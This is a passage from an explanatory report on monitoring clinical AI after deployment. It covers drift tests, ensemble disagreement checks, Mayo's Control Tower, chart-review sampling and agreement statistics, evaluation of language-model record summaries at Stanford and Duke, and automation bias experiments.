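| Total | 200 | 30% | 100 | 100 | 25 |

Without early treatment, 35 of the 100 treated patients would have deteriorated. The nurses prevent 20 of those cases, so 15 remain. The ordinary PPV is 40 of 200, or 20%, and the PPV among untreated patients is 25%. Both are below the 30% PPV that the alert would have if nobody acted on it.

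Weighting can recover the 30%. In the higher-risk group, one patient in four went untreated, so each untreated patient stands for four, and the nine deteriorations count as 36. In the lower-risk group, each untreated patient stands for one and a half, so the 16 deteriorations count as 24. The total is 60 of 200, or 30%. This only works if the record contains the information the nurses used to decide whom to treat. If they treated some patients because those patients looked grey and sweaty, and nobody wrote that down, the weighted figure will be too low. Weighting also fails if the nurses treat everyone, because there are no untreated patients to weight.

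Under conditions set out in the 2022 paper, a hospital may be able to skip the weighting and chart only the patients who received standard care. For example, if nurses choose whom to treat in the same way every month, a figure of 25% still underestimates the alert's PPV, but a fall from 25% to 15% is a useful warning. The assumption becomes doubtful when staffing changes or when nurses lose faith in the alert and respond to fewer flags.

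*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) uses a model for 30-day readmission as its example and treats the choice of what to detect as a causal question. That choice determines whether ordinary records are enough or the hospital needs data from an intervention. For instance, withholding the alert for a small random sample of patients would give a clean comparison, but few hospitals would want to do this with an alert they believe prevents deaths.

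### Input drift tests

Checks that don't need outcome data avoid both problems. An input drift test compares a recent sample of inputs with a reference sample, such as the training data or data from a period when the model worked well. For a numerical input such as breathing rate, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two distributions. For a yes-or-no input, a chi-squared test compares the proportions. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. Testing each ward's data daily would probably have detected the invented hospital's faulty breathing-rate readings within days, whereas the monthly PPV didn't reveal them until the end of March.

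A scan has too many pixels to test one at a time, so software can first compress each image to a few hundred numbers or use the model's own outputs as a summary. It then measures how far apart the recent and reference groups are, often with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. To check whether the distance is larger than chance would produce, it repeatedly shuffles the images between the groups and measures the distance again.

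Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tested this approach in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, between 2016 and 2020. The model looked for 14 findings. COVID-19 provided a natural experiment because it brought an unfamiliar pattern of lung damage and kept many other patients away. A test that combined compressed images with model outputs detected the change, with some delay, and later detected the end of the first wave. The model's average AUROC, the standard measure of how well it ranks patients, stayed about the same.

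The inputs drifted without measurable harm, but the measurement had two weaknesses. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings the model was scored on, so failing to name it could not lower the model's score. The correct answers also came from software that read radiologists' reports, and drift can affect that software too. Kore and colleagues recommend using drift tests to prompt re-evaluation of a model, especially when correct answers are slow or expensive to obtain.

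The team also created artificial drift by adding patients of one type to samples of 4,000 images. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients aged 65 and over only once it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference and warned that the tests may protect some groups less well than others. The test detected an increase in male patients once it reached 40% in samples of 4,000 images, but with 500 images it detected none of the increases the team tried, up to 50%. A small hospital might need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

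Drift tests can also show when a sample that staff review by hand no longer matches the hospital's patients. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men. If the software raises false alarms for 8% of men and 20% of women, the sample gives an overall rate of about 9%. If the patient population shifted to 90% women, the true rate would be about 19%, but the unchanged sample would still give about 9%.

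Drift can cause harm in some groups. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals. When two of the hospitals upgraded their test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, their shift detector found no shift. At another hospital, it found shifts when the number of tests for BNP (a marker of heart failure) changed, and again when the number of tests for D-dimer (a marker of clotting) changed.

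Both of those shifts came with worse predictions for some patients. AUROC, which runs from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1, fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease in both cases. With the BNP shift, it also fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases. A hospital that had watched only for equipment changes would have checked the harmless troponin upgrade and missed the changes in how often doctors ordered tests.

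The choice of period also affected what the detector found. Subasri and colleagues detected no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but found one in April 2020 with a moving 14-day window. The study gives conflicting dates for the BNP and D-dimer changes, placing each in 2015 in one passage and in the later period in another. It also reports that retraining the model after detected shifts raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely above chance, so other teams should confirm the gain before anyone relies on it.

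The opposite failure is harm without input drift. Suppose doctors begin giving a new drug that keeps most patients with low blood pressure out of danger. The hypothetical alert would receive the same readings and flag the same people, so every input test would pass. But fewer of those patients would deteriorate, and nurses would spend time on patients who no longer need it.

Hospitals can miss input drift if they don't record the characteristic that has changed. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of software that screens for diabetic retinopathy. Its makers may test it on images from a mix of clinics and cameras, but a hospital may then use it mainly at sites with poor image quality. If nobody has recorded image quality, comparing patients' ages and sexes will not reveal the problem.

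### Disagreement between models

The checks so far concern groups of patients, but a radiologist reading one scan would also like to know whether to trust the AI on that scan. Most methods of estimating a model's confidence need access to its training data or internal workings, which vendors rarely provide. At Stanford, Fang, Johnston and colleagues developed the Ensemble Monitoring Model, which needs only the product's answer. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) reports their test of it on software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans.

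The ensemble consists of five neural networks with different designs. The team trained them on 18,370 scans from a public competition to do the same job as the product. The product and all five networks analyze each new scan, and the software counts how many of the five give the same answer as the product. That count determines how much the radiologist should rely on the product's answer.

| Networks that agree with the product | Product reports a bleed | Product reports no bleed |
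|---|---|---|
| 5 | More confidence | More confidence |
| 3 or 4 | No change | No change |
| 1 or 2 | Less confidence | No change |
| 0 | Less confidence | Less confidence |

When confidence is lower, the radiologist can set the product's answer aside and read the scan in the usual way.

Fang and colleagues tested the ensemble on 2,919 past scans, of which 1,315 showed a bleed. The FDA-cleared product was wrong on 592.

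| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

The product was about four times as likely to be wrong when at least one network disagreed with it. But all five networks made the same mistake as the product on 138 scans, almost a quarter of its errors. These scans mostly showed very small bleeds, or calcium deposits and tumours that looked like bleeds. Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence.

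Missed bleeds make up most of the errors. The published counts match the data set's totals only if "positive" and "negative" refer to the product's answers. On that reading, the product missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, and all five networks also missed 117 of those. The rules would also leave many of the other 415 without a warning of reduced confidence. For example, if the product reports no bleed but three of the five networks find one, the radiologist gets no warning, because the rule for negative answers requires all five to disagree with the product.

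The team based its rules on radiologists' advice and on the product's accuracy at each level of agreement, so that the product would be clearly less accurate than usual on scans marked as low confidence. The team counted the low-confidence scans that the product still got right as false alarms. It then resampled the data to represent settings where bleeds are more or less common. The gains below are relative increases in the product's accuracy.

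| Share of scans with a bleed | Gain when it reports a bleed | False alarms | Gain when it reports none | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The ensemble's gain for positive answers is largest where bleeds are rare, because a larger share of the product's positive answers are wrong there. For negative answers, Fang and colleagues found a favourable balance only where 30% of scans showed a bleed. At Stanford, the rate was about 35% among inpatients, 9% among outpatients and 6.5% in the emergency department. A single set of rules might therefore suit inpatient wards but frustrate emergency radiologists.

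The gains are best read as upper limits. Fang and colleagues assumed that a radiologist who rechecks a scan always gets it right. They also compared the ensemble with the product working alone, although in practice a radiologist reads every scan and would already catch some of the product's errors. The two percentages in each pair measure different things. A missed bleed can kill someone, while an unnecessary second look takes a few minutes, so a hospital might reasonably accept more false alarms than the team did.

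An ensemble also takes work to build. Error detection improved with more training scans, up to about 10,000, and with more networks, up to four or five. Someone has to label those scans correctly and repeat the work for each type of product. The policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) adds that performance differed by gender, age and race. It recommends that policymakers consider requiring vendors to support monitoring as a condition of deployment, because many hospitals could not do this work alone.

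The team suggests that hospitals could also plot the ensemble's level of agreement over time and treat a sudden change as a warning of drift, without needing outcome data, but they have not tested this. The plot would miss a change in scanner settings that caused the same errors in the product and all five networks, because agreement would stay high.

### False alarms across many models

A hospital with 40 models and 10 measures for each has 400 results to check every month. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate, the usual level in research, staff will get about 20 false alarms a month even when every model is working normally. Three-sigma limits have a false alarm rate of about 0.27%, which gives about one a month. If each alarm takes three hours to investigate, using three-sigma limits reduces the time wasted on false alarms from about 60 hours a month to about three.

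Three-sigma limits produce fewer false alarms than two-sigma limits but miss more real faults. With two-sigma limits, the lower limit for the invented alert would be 23.5%, and a lasting fall in PPV to 20% would trigger a signal in about nine months out of ten, compared with about five out of ten with three-sigma limits. It makes sense to use two-sigma limits for a few measures where delay would be dangerous and three-sigma limits for everything else.

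Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with formal hypothesis tests that have known error rates. One test checks whether the data have changed since launch. If they have, a second checks whether performance has dropped by more than a margin the hospital chose in advance, based on clinical importance. The team would then look for the patients most affected. For hospitals running hundreds of checks at once, they suggest methods that control the false discovery rate (the expected share of alarms that are false) as results come in.

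Suppose the invented hospital decides to tolerate a fall in PPV of up to five points. With a year of normal data for comparison and a 5% error rate, one month's PPV would have to drop to just under 20% for the test to show that the true fall was larger than five points. A drop of seven points, to 23%, would not be enough.

That result would not mean the alert was fine. Dolin and colleagues describe this test as useful for showing that performance has held up, but it starts from the hypothesis that any fall is small enough to tolerate. A hospital with very little data would rarely reject that hypothesis, however bad its model was. To show that PPV has held up, the test has to start from the hypothesis that PPV has fallen by more than five points, and require enough data to rule that out.

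Performance tests also need correct answers for recent patients, and Dolin and colleagues focus largely on ways to manage with fewer. Instead of a random sample, staff can label the most informative cases, such as those where several models disagree. The paper cites work in which this made tests more likely to detect a change without raising the false alarm rate. Difficult cases will contain more errors than a random sample, so the raw error rate from such a sample overstates the model's overall error rate. Staff can also use a substitute outcome that is available sooner, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, but its relationship to the outcome that matters can change over time.

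This position paper reports no experiments in its main text and does not cover language models. It acknowledges that its tests need more data as the number of inputs grows, and that slow declines and declines confined to small groups of patients are unsolved problems.

### Mayo Clinic's Control Tower

Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024) give the best account here of what such statistics detect in daily use, in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*. They maintain Control Tower, a model that estimates which inpatients at two Mayo Clinic hospitals in Minnesota need palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness. Mayo put the model into use in 2018. It has 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day.

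The team has no record of which patients needed palliative care. Consultations would be a poor substitute because the palliative care staff follow the scores, and a high score can itself lead to a consultation. The monitoring platform therefore does not chart PPV or sensitivity. It compares the risk scores and every input from the past two weeks with those from the training data, and tracks missing values and the number of predictions each day.

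Four members of the development team take monthly turns at monitoring. The person on duty checks the platform every Monday and Thursday. Each check takes five to ten minutes if nothing is wrong, which adds up to about an hour a month. Checking forty such models would take roughly 30 to 60 hours a month, not counting time spent investigating problems.

The platform marks an input red when it differs from the training data at the 5% level. With 126 inputs, about six would turn red by chance. With so many predictions a day, a difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. The platform therefore lists how much each input contributes to the model, so that staff can consider an input's importance as well as the size of its change when deciding what to investigate.

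Faust and colleagues published 14 sample entries from the error log, covering August 2019 to May 2023. Only one concerned drift in an input. Most of the rest were problems with databases, servers and data connections, such as a nightly database update that ran late and spoiled the morning's scores, a certificate change and a server reboot that nobody had mentioned to the team. Most of these problems cleared up the same day. For faults like these, a daily count of predictions or an automatic error message may be more useful than any test of drift.

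People had to diagnose a few of the problems. The drifting input was troponin, and the platform showed a gradual fall in the number of tests, which could have meant that doctors were ordering fewer. Staff traced the fall to a laboratory code created after the team trained the model. The software was not counting tests recorded under that code. They linked the new code to the old input and did not have to retrain the model. Automatic retraining would have taught the model from records in which many troponin results appeared to be missing.

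A query for diagnoses also stopped working in November 2022, after another group restructured the database behind it, and staff had to work out why. The following April, an unintended change to the format of the model's data caused errors. In cases like these, software can report that something has failed, but someone who knows the system has to find out who changed what.

People also had to decide whether a change mattered, which Faust and colleagues describe as one of the more subjective parts of monitoring. One team member might dismiss a 5% shift in an input while another would want to act at once, so the person on duty emailed colleagues about any shift and they decided together. The team sorts errors into technical faults, shifts with a known cause, shifts with no known cause and losses of performance. Someone has to investigate an unexplained shift before it can be reclassified as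 explained. When the paper was written, the team was building an automated monitor but expected people would still have to check it.

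## Having people review samples of the AI's output

Control Tower has no outcome data, but a palliative care doctor could read 100 patients' charts and work out which patients needed palliative care. This is case review, in which trained people judge individual AI outputs against the patient's record or images after the event. It takes far longer per patient than calculating a statistic, so hospitals can only review a sample, and what they can conclude depends on how they choose the sample.

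### Choosing which charts to read

The invented hospital uses case review to find misses, which are patients the alert did not flag who then deteriorated. Some are easy to find because they went to intensive care. Others appear only in a few lines of the nursing notes, for example when a ward team rescues someone overnight with fluids and oxygen. In a normal month, 40 of the 1,800 unflagged patients are misses, but the staff don't know how many misses there are and have time to read only 100 charts.

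If reviewers pick the charts at random, they will find about two misses a month on average, and none in about one month in ten.

The alert's scores can help staff choose which charts to read, because patients just below the threshold are more likely to deteriorate than those far below it. Suppose the 200 unflagged patients with the highest scores include 25 of the misses, and the other 1,600 include 15. If staff read 60 charts from the high-scoring group and 40 from the rest, they will find about eight misses on average, nearly all of them in the high-scoring group.

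Eight cases are much more useful than two for working out what is going wrong. If nurses had entered the blood pressure late in five of the eight, the team would know where to look next. The team still needs the 40 charts from the rest because some of the worst failures get very low scores, as can happen when a patient's abnormal blood results never reach the alert.

Staff can also read extra charts from a small group of patients, or from the week after a software update. Software should draw the charts at random within each group, because people who choose charts themselves tend to pick short, tidy ones.

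### Rating the charts

Before the review begins, the team writes a rating guide that defines what the readers are looking for. For the alert, "deteriorated" might mean that within 24 hours of the score the patient had an unplanned transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or an emergency call that led to new treatment, or died unexpectedly. The guide also has to specify how to rate borderline cases, such as a patient who goes to intensive care for planned monitoring after surgery. The team tests the guide on about 20 charts from outside the sample, rewrites any parts the readers interpreted differently, and then makes no further changes.

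The same discipline applies when software does the rating. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) describes how researchers used a language model to determine from radiologists' reports whether a scan showed a blood clot in the lungs. They drew 500 reports at random from 17 facilities, set 200 aside, and finalised the model's instructions using the other 300 before testing it on the 200. If they had adjusted the instructions after seeing those 200 reports, the test would have overstated the model's accuracy.

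Two people should rate each chart without seeing the alert's score or each other's answers. A nurse who knows that the alert did not fire may be more likely to call an ambiguous night uneventful. In the lung clot study, trainee radiologists labelled half of the 200 test reports and a senior radiologist verified their labels, while three senior radiologists adjudicated the other half. Verifying is quicker than labelling from scratch, but the second person has already seen an answer and may accept it too easily.

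When the two readers disagree, they discuss the chart, and a third reader decides if they still can't agree. The team should keep the original ratings, because it needs them to measure how consistently people apply the guide. The simplest measure is the share of charts on which the readers agree. For the 100 charts from the targeted sample, the ratings might look like this:

| | Reader B: deteriorated | Reader B: did not |
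|---|---|---|
| Reader A: deteriorated | 6 | 3 |
| Reader A: did not | 3 | 88 |

The readers agree on 94 charts, but that is less impressive than it sounds because most patients plainly did not deteriorate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Each reader found deterioration in 9% of charts. If they had assigned those ratings at random, they would have agreed on about 83.6% of charts (0.09 × 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.91). They actually agreed on 94%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

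Kappa is unreliable when the event is rare. Suppose each reader finds two deteriorations in the random sample, but they have only one patient in common. They agree on 98 of the 100 charts, and kappa is 0.49. If one reader changes her mind about the shared patient, they still agree on 97 charts, but kappa drops to just below zero. A team should therefore publish the counts along with kappa, and measure agreement on a set of charts with many deteriorations.

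### Estimating the total for all patients

If a team found eight misses in 100 targeted charts, applying that rate to all 1,800 patients would give an estimate of 144 misses when there are really 40. The team therefore has to weight each chart by the number of patients it represents.

| Unflagged patients | Number | Charts read | Patients per chart | Misses found, on average | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
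| Highest scores | 200 | 60 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 25 |
| All others | 1,600 | 40 | 40 | 0.4 | 15 |
| Total | 1,800 | 100 | | 7.9 | 40 |

The weighted estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one month. In about two months out of three, the 40 charts from the larger group contain no misses, and the estimate is around 25. When they contain one, that miss counts as 40 patients and the estimate jumps to around 65.

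The standard error measures this variation. For a group of N patients, of whom a share p are misses, reading n charts gives an estimated total with

standard error = N × √( p(1 − p)/n × (1 − n/N) )

The standard error is 26 for the 100 random charts. For the targeted sample, the team squares the standard errors of the two groups, adds the squares and takes the square root, which gives 25. Targeting finds four times as many misses but makes the estimate only slightly more precise.

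The monitoring plan requires action if sensitivity falls below 50%, which would mean more than 60 misses a month if the alert still caught 60 deteriorations. To tell 60 misses from 40 with reasonable confidence, the hospital needs a standard error of about 10. That takes about 500 randomly chosen charts, or 250 hours of work if two readers each spend 15 minutes on every chart. With the best split between the two groups, about 355 charts would be enough, but 248 would have to come from the lower-scoring group, where staff find few misses.

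A hospital can reasonably do both kinds of review, reading a small targeted sample every month to find examples to learn from and a large sample once a year, or after a major update, to measure the rate. It can also pool the monthly samples if it weights them. A year of monthly samples would give the average monthly number of misses with a standard error of about seven, provided the alert had not changed during that year.

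### Reading only the disagreements

For most scans, a radiology department already has a radiologist's report to compare with the AI's answer. Experts can then spend their time on the scans where the two disagree. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that comparing reports with the AI's answers by hand was fairly common, although ten participants were not yet monitoring their AI at all.

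Experts can save a lot of work by reviewing only the scans on which the software and radiologists disagree. The trade publication Respiratory Therapy reports on a study of software that looked for lung clots in more than 32,000 scans. The software and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of them, which left roughly 700 for experts to settle. The experts sided with the radiologists in 88.7% of the disagreements. Radiologists found 15% of the confirmed clots after the software missed them.

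However, if the software and the radiologist both missed a clot, they agreed, so no expert looked at the scan. The 15% does not include such clots, so the software's true miss rate could be higher. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) reports a partial remedy in a study of a tool that detects bleeding in the brain. Several language models read the radiologists' reports and voted on whether each described a bleed. Two senior radiologists then checked every case where the vote differed from the tool's result, plus a small sample of cases where they matched. To estimate an overall error rate from such a review, a team would have to give each checked agreement much more weight than each disagreement. The senior radiologists reviewed reports, so a bleed that the original radiologist overlooked would still go unnoticed unless someone reread the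 scan.

If the AI reports scans on its own, there is no second opinion to compare with its reports. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns against relying on reports of harm, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices. It also suggests that radiologists could report a random selection of the X-rays that the software called normal, as a continuing audit. The selection would need to be large. If the software wrongly cleared one X-ray in 200, radiologists would have to read 600 to find about three mistakes.

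### Why language model systems depend more on human review

Software can check an alert against whether the predicted event happened, but it can't mark a summary of a patient's record against an answer key, since two good doctors would summarise the same record differently and both summaries might be fine. The errors in a summary are also scattered through text that is mostly correct and reads well.

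Omissions are the hardest errors to find because there is nothing on the page to check. Suppose a surgeon asks the AI to summarize a patient's record before a hip operation. The summary's 12 statements are all true, but it leaves out that the patient takes a blood thinner. A reviewer who only checked each statement against the record would give the summary a perfect score, even though the patient could bleed badly during the operation.

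To catch omissions, reviewers have to write down what the summary should contain before they read it. For surgery, the list would include blood thinners, allergies, heart disease and past problems with anaesthetics. Reviewers can then rate three things separately: statements the record does not support, statements it contradicts, and listed items the summary leaves out. They should also rate how much harm each error could do, so that a misspelt surname does not count as much as a tenfold dose. The list depends on what the summary is for, so someone who does that work has to help write the list.

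### How Stanford evaluates and monitors ChatEHR

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a system at Stanford that gives a language model a patient's record. Staff can run it on fixed tasks, which Stanford calls automations, or ask it their own questions in a chat window.

Clinicians prepare reference answers for a set of real patients to test an automation, such as one that finds patients who may be suitable for hospice care. The team reruns those cases whenever someone updates or withdraws the underlying language model. It also periodically re-extracts data for some of the same patients to check that the system still retrieves the right information. As they work, clinicians mark whether they agree with the automation's output, and the team adds their verdicts to the reference set.

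Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions, and with 77.9% of suggestions that a patient might benefit from joint care by surgeons and medical doctors. Like PPV, these figures don't show how many suitable patients the automation missed. The target agreement rate varies by task. Stanford aims for only 10% agreement on its screen for infections after surgery, because it designed the screen to miss few infections, even if that means many false alarms.

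Reference answers don't work for the chat window because nobody knows in advance what users will ask. A physician scored 150 answers to choose among three versions of the system's standing instructions. Each version had answered five questions about each of ten patients. Shah and colleagues then found that users most often asked for summaries, so they concentrated on errors in those. They counted a statement as a hallucination if the checking software found no support for it in the record, and as an inaccuracy if the record contradicted it.

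| | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with no more than one error of either type | 44% | 50% |

The 719 summaries came from a 10% sample of conversations. If the sample was typical, ChatEHR wrote about 7,000 summaries in those 12 weeks, with more than 16,000 such errors. Half of the sampled summaries had one error or none, so the other half must have averaged about four. The small improvement since the pilot could be due to chance or to a different mix of users and questions.

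A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted the hallucinations. The software cut each summary and the patient's record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters. For each piece of the summary, it retrieved up to 200 of the most similar pieces of the record and used Gemini to check whether they supported every fact in the summary piece. If the search missed the relevant piece of the record, a true statement could count as a hallucination. Shah and colleagues do not report comparing Gemini's judgments with those of clinicians.

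The method also misses omissions because it only examines what the summary contains, so the true number of errors per summary could be well above 2.33. The averages give a note attributed to the wrong doctor the same weight as a wrong laboratory value, although Gemini is also instructed to give a harm rating from 1 to 5.

A manual review of the pilot's errors gave the developers more specific problems to work on. Most errors concerned the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, who had done what, or the overall plan of care. In one type of error, the system described tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. Stanford now plans to link each extracted fact to its place in the record so that users can check it more easily.

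### How Duke reviews prompts for Scout

Duke's record search platform, Scout, already gives each claim a citation that users can click to see the source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 users ran 80,465 tasks in 11 months. Reviewing each task would be impossible. But users can save a prompt and run it again on other patients, so Duke reviews the saved prompts and asks for more evidence as more people use a prompt.

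| Number of users | Evidence required | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval, but the user checks every answer | The user |
| About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success on each of accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least 5 patients | Local team |
| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 runs evaluated on the same points and on safety | Local team, with central review |
| Everyone eligible | Continuing automated fact-checks, consistency checks and audits by a language model | Central governance |

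Review effort is greatest where a bad prompt would affect the most patients, but the early checks are easy to pass. With five patients, a success rate above 85% requires all five answers to be good, and a prompt that fails one time in five would achieve that about a third of the time. More than half the time, even 30 runs would include no example of an error that occurs once in 50 runs. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. By the end of the study, users had run 752 saved prompts, and only two had been approved for the whole health system.

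Duke's best example of the value of expert readers comes from April 2026, when clinicians evaluating a prompt for discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses written out in words and added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and Yeh and colleagues say that only reviewers who knew how clinicians document medication could have spotted the mistake. The team told the model to copy medication information word for word and never to calculate doses, and later added this rule to Scout's general instructions, which protected people using other prompts too. The clinicians found the error before the prompt went into clinical use, so the case doesn't show how well monitoring works after launch.

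In an earlier randomised trial of Scout, reviewers checked 187 of its claims by hand and found none that it had made up. That is encouraging, but a sample of this size could easily miss a fabrication rate of 1%, and the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1.6%. The result also doesn't show that Scout is more accurate than ChatEHR, because people checked Scout's claims for fabrication, while Gemini checked ChatEHR's summaries for anything the record did not support.

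Duke logs every run of a saved prompt with its answer and citations, so staff who find an error can identify the users it may have affected. They can also rerun the same prompt after a change of model. Without those logs, reviewers who found a dose error in a live prompt could not tell which patients were at risk.

### Checking one language model with another

Language models are attractive as judges because they are cheap. *Who labels best?*, a comparison of radiologists, simple rules and language models as labellers of lung scan reports, describes manual chart review as slow and liable to vary between readers and sites. But checking whether a report mentions a clot is much easier than judging a summary, because there is usually one right answer. A model that labels reports well may still judge summaries poorly.

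Like an alert, a judge misses some real errors and raises some false alarms. Suppose the invented hospital's note-writing tool produces 1,000 visit notes a month, and 100 contain a serious error. The judge catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900.

| Invented example, one month | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the note | 80 | 90 | 170 |
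| Judge passes the note | 20 | 810 | 830 |

If the hospital relied on the judge alone, it would report errors in 17% of notes when the real figure is 10%. If clinicians read all 170 flagged notes and removed the false alarms, they would report 8%. The remaining 20 errors are among the 830 notes that the judge did not flag. Clinicians would have to read some of those too, but a random sample of 100 would contain only about two errors, which is the same sampling problem the hospital had with the alert.

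Duke uses its language model judge only as a first screen, and a person must confirm a finding before anyone reports it as fact. This check catches false alarms but not the errors the judge misses. A hospital that wants an error rate also needs clinicians to read a random sample of the answers the judge passed, and to weight the results to match how the answers were sampled.

The judge also has to be monitored. If its vendor updates it, the reported error rate may rise or fall even though the notes are the same. The hospital can keep a set of notes that clinicians have already rated and have the judge rate them again after every update, much as Stanford reruns its reference cases.

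### Predicting which answers users will reject

Predicting which answers are likely to be bad can also reduce how much reviewers have to read. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, tried this with a language model system built into the health record at an academic medical centre. Users could rate each answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Over about seven months, they rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%), of which 878 remained after the team cleaned the data.

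The team built a simple statistical model to predict a thumbs down before the system had written its answer. The model used the wording of the question, the user's profession and department, and which of two language models would reply. The team trained it on the first eight weeks of ratings and used the next four to choose its settings. For the following 19 weeks, they tested the model on each new week's ratings and then retrained it with them.

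The model's AUROC was 0.719, better than chance but far from reliable. It was right about 65% of the time. Users accepted 61% of the answers they rated, so always predicting acceptance would have been nearly as accurate. GPT-4.1 made the same prediction and was right only 55% of the time, even with details about the user. It did not see the answers either, so its result does not measure how well a language model can judge a finished text.

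Unell and colleagues could make the model stricter or looser by changing its threshold. Users rejected 168 of the 427 answers in the test period.

| Setting | Questions flagged | Answers that users then rejected | Share of all rejections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 | 22 (88%) | 13% |
| Middle | 263 | 138 (52%) | 82% |
| Loose | 415 | 167 (40%) | 99% |

The team proposes using the strict setting to decide when the system should decline to answer and a loose one to trigger warnings or further checks. But the loosest setting catches nearly every rejection only because it flags 97% of the questions, and a warning on almost every answer would soon lose its effect.

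The strict setting looks more useful for choosing what to review. If reviewers read the 25 answers it flagged, they would find 22 that users rejected, compared with about 10 in a random sample of 25. That comparison covers only rated answers, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. A rejected answer also isn't necessarily wrong, since professions differ in what they expect from a summary.

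Users may also accept a wrong answer. A doctor who sees a plausible but wrong total dose in a discharge summary has no reason to click thumbs down, so a model trained on these clicks would not learn to flag such errors. Reviewers who use predicted rejections to choose their sample still need to include some randomly chosen answers and to have someone who knows how to read the doses.

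## Collecting warnings from the clinicians who use the AI

A doctor who finds a wrong dose in an AI-written discharge summary has to correct the summary before anyone acts on it and tell the staff who monitor the system. Telling them protects other patients whose summaries might contain the same mistake. If she only corrects the summary, her own patient is safe, but the monitoring staff don't know that anything went wrong.

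Hospitals often expect the same clinician to notice the AI's errors and report them, but each task has a different obstacle. Clinicians miss errors because a plausible output gives them little reason to look further. They don't report the errors they find because reporting takes time and does nothing for the patient in front of them.

### Experiments on whether clinicians catch errors

Researchers can measure how well clinicians catch wrong AI outputs by showing them some and counting how many they miss. Two experiments published in 2023, before most of today's language model systems reached hospitals, found that clinicians missed many of them.

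In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they presented as an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
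|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The radiologists also saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have rated the same 12 without a suggestion.

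A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) on brain scans from 20 patients. On scans with a false AI finding, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 both times. This is more reassuring about experts than the mammography results, but 30 readings are too few to show that experience fully protects readers from the AI's errors.

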